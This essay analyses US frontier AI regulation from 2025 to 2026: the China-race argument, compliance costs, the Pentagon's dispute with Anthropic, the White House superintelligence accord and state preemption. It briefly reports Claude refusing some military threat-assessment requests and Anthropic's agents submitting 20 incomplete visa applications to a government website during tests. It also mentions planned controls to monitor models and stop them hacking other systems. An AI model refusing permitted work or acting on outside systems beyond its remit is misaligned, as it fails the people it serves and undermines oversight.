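The Trump administration argues that the United States is in a race with China and can't risk slowing its own companies down. Trump used this argument in December 2025 to justify an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so he sees little danger to weigh against the harm of losing the race.

People who take the danger seriously can also worry about China. American law doesn't protect Americans from a model that a Chinese laboratory trains and runs in China. If the most capable systems came from China, careful American developers would have slowed themselves down without making anyone much safer.

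How much a rule would help China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. If a law makes them test each model for an extra month while their researchers carry on with the next one, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If a law slows the research itself by 10%, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and disappears in less than seven years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes little sense to treat all rules alike. Requiring companies to publish a safety framework neither delays releases nor slows research. California's proposed cap on using AI to automate AI research could slow research, so the argument about China is a serious objection to that cap.

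Some safety rules would help the United States stay ahead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the country would lose its lead in a day, however fast its researchers worked. Requiring companies to protect their weights would make such a theft less likely. Security was the weakest area when outside researchers scored the companies on the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

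Chinese developers, like American ones, face binding rules, including rules for public chatbots. But the chatbot rules aim mainly at political control, and Chinese officials wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous internal experiment.

The administration's policy on computer chips weakens its argument. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But a shipment of that size would probably help Chinese developers more than a law requiring Anthropic to report its accidents would. Supporters of the sales reply that selling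 the chips keeps China dependent on American technology.

A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions. In the economic model of an AI race, a leader can do this when it is far ahead, but not when a rival is close behind. If the risk that China might catch up means American companies must never slow down, they will be in the same position as a company with no lead.

### Expensive rules and wrong rules

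Senator Rand Paul made the argument about cost in September 2026, when fellow Republican John Kennedy wanted the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require advanced models to have a kill switch that their developers control. Paul objected that AI would soon be everywhere and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His worry is reasonable for a vague law, but it applies much less to a law that covers only developers of the largest models, since that law wouldn't cover the prescription software.

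In a broader argument quoted by Hiltzik, Altman calls for a "lighter touch" and says that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Hiltzik finds this alarming, but every society accepts some road deaths in exchange for cars. With AI, however, Altman's company would receive much of the benefit, while strangers could suffer much of the harm.

Nobody has published a measurement of what it costs to comply with the frontier laws. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses would cost about €29,000 a year for each AI system. A company without a quality management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and concern products such as software for screening job applicants. Testing a frontier model properly costs far more, but the large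 developers already do much of this testing voluntarily, so a law would add only the cost of the rest.

Better evidence comes from another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues studied millions of apps in Google's store and found that the law caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of the apps that developers never made might have become popular. Rules for a whole industry may therefore do more harm than legislators expect.

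That privacy law applied to small developers as well as large ones, whereas the American frontier AI laws impose most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Having to publish a safety framework won't make a company of that size give up its main business. For the largest developers, the main cost would come from rules that delay a profitable model, and no American law does that yet.

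Legal rules can also be wrong, and companies have to follow them anyway. If a law had fixed Anthropic's original three-month interval between tests, the company would have had to keep rushing the tests until the legislature changed the law. But Anthropic's freedom to change its own rules also let it drop its promise to pause.

Legislators can limit the damage from a law by giving it an expiry date. In June, two members of the House published a draft bill whose audit and transparency duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Legislators can also let an agency update the technical rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that a later bill from the same two members gives an agency strong powers to do this, and that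 Anthropic's draft gives it almost none.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All these remedies require a government that people can trust with more power. Most Americans have little confidence that their government will regulate AI well, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave them a new reason for doubt.

Anthropic sold its model Claude to the American military on the condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which let it remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using the model in their work for the department.

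Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had acted unlawfully. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes her finding that officials acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

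On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law covers "any person" who could disrupt a system, so the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions.

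The Pentagon had a serious argument. An elected government is supposed to decide how the military operates within the law, and a supplier that can change its product's behaviour has some power over that decision. A commander also can't rely on a system that may refuse to work, and according to PJ Media, Claude had already refused some requests that involved threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence.

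But the Pentagon could have bought a different model without labelling Anthropic a risk. It applied the label because Anthropic kept two safety limits, and this also cost the company business with other contractors. If officials will do that under a procurement law, they might also use a power to shut down models against a company they dislike. The Straits Times reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

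This history helps explain Anthropic's bill. Bullock, who thinks the bill is too weak, concedes that limiting emergency powers might make sense if you don't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Making the executive branch convince a judge first is a nuisance in an emergency, but it is a useful protection against a vengeful president.

It is a weaker argument against having a law at all. The Pentagon needed no frontier AI law to blacklist Anthropic. Officials who lack a specific power may stretch a general one, as Henderson thought they had done here, and then nobody knows the limits in advance. A frontier law could specify who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. For example, it could let an independent agency halt a model for three days while a judge decides whether to extend the order.

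Governments may also lack the knowledge to regulate well. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters in September. That is true at present, partly because the government pays for so few experts who could do it. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. At a run rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $100 million, the average yearly share of that funding, in less than 14 hours.

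### The White House accord

Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord contains four main promises. CNA reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December on dates for carrying them out.

| Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and stop them from hacking or entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
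| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The December dates are also in an odd order, because the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check.

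Microsoft and Amazon train AI models, and their leaders attended the meeting at the White House. They didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is still better in some ways than the White House commitments of 2023. It provides for outside checks and includes dates, and government officials have already met the companies to discuss progress. Its text also says it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

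People who oppose regulation because they fear regulatory capture have the most reason to object to the accord, because the companies set the standards, pay the auditors and face no penalty if they fail. The accord makes more sense for people who worry mainly about China or about cost.

The administration hasn't kept entirely to self-regulation either. In June it set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reports. One of Clayton's reasons was that Anthropic's agents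 had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

Clayton's force is also studying how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agrees that laws on defective products and negligence already apply to developers. But before an accident, these laws don't make a company tell anyone what its models can do.

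Britain lacks binding frontier rules for different reasons. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms that July. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By the autumn of 2026 they still hadn't introduced one. The government relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators but needs the companies' permission to test them.

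### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Technology groups support it because they say differing state rules are too great a burden, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports. For frontier safety, the burden is still small, because California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, and a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The complaint will become more convincing if a dozen other states pass conflicting laws.

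The early attempts at preemption would have removed state rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

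In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. The maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that skipped six months of promised testing could have faced about $180 million for one continuing violation. That is much more than under state law, but far less than the $4 billion the developer gained in the earlier example.

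In other ways the draft was weaker than the laws it would have replaced. It would have given developers five times as long as New York and Illinois do to report most incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. It lists consumer groups and the largest American union federation among the critics of the preemption clause. In *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

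Preemption also removes a safeguard against a bad federal government. If Washington fails to regulate, or uses its powers to punish a company it dislikes, a state can at least keep demanding information. People who most distrust the federal government therefore have a good reason to keep the state laws.

### Congress after the midterms

No federal frontier AI law has passed. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with the safety provisions from their draft. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a vote in December.

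The Senate made less progress. On 29 September the Democrat Mark Warner asked it to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Paul had stopped Kennedy's kill switch bill in the same way two weeks earlier. These defeats are weak evidence of how a full vote would go, because one objection was enough each time. Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

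The elections of 3 November changed what each side can expect from waiting. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

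That change would remove the industry's main benefit from the deal, because companies may face different rules in different states if states can still pass stricter laws. Supporters of preemption have until early January, while Republicans still control both chambers, to pass something closer to the original. Mowshowitz warned in October that they might try.

The Democrats won't be able to pass a law alone after that. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump still opposes federal legislation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but for the Republicans among them, voting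 against Trump would be much harder than joining.
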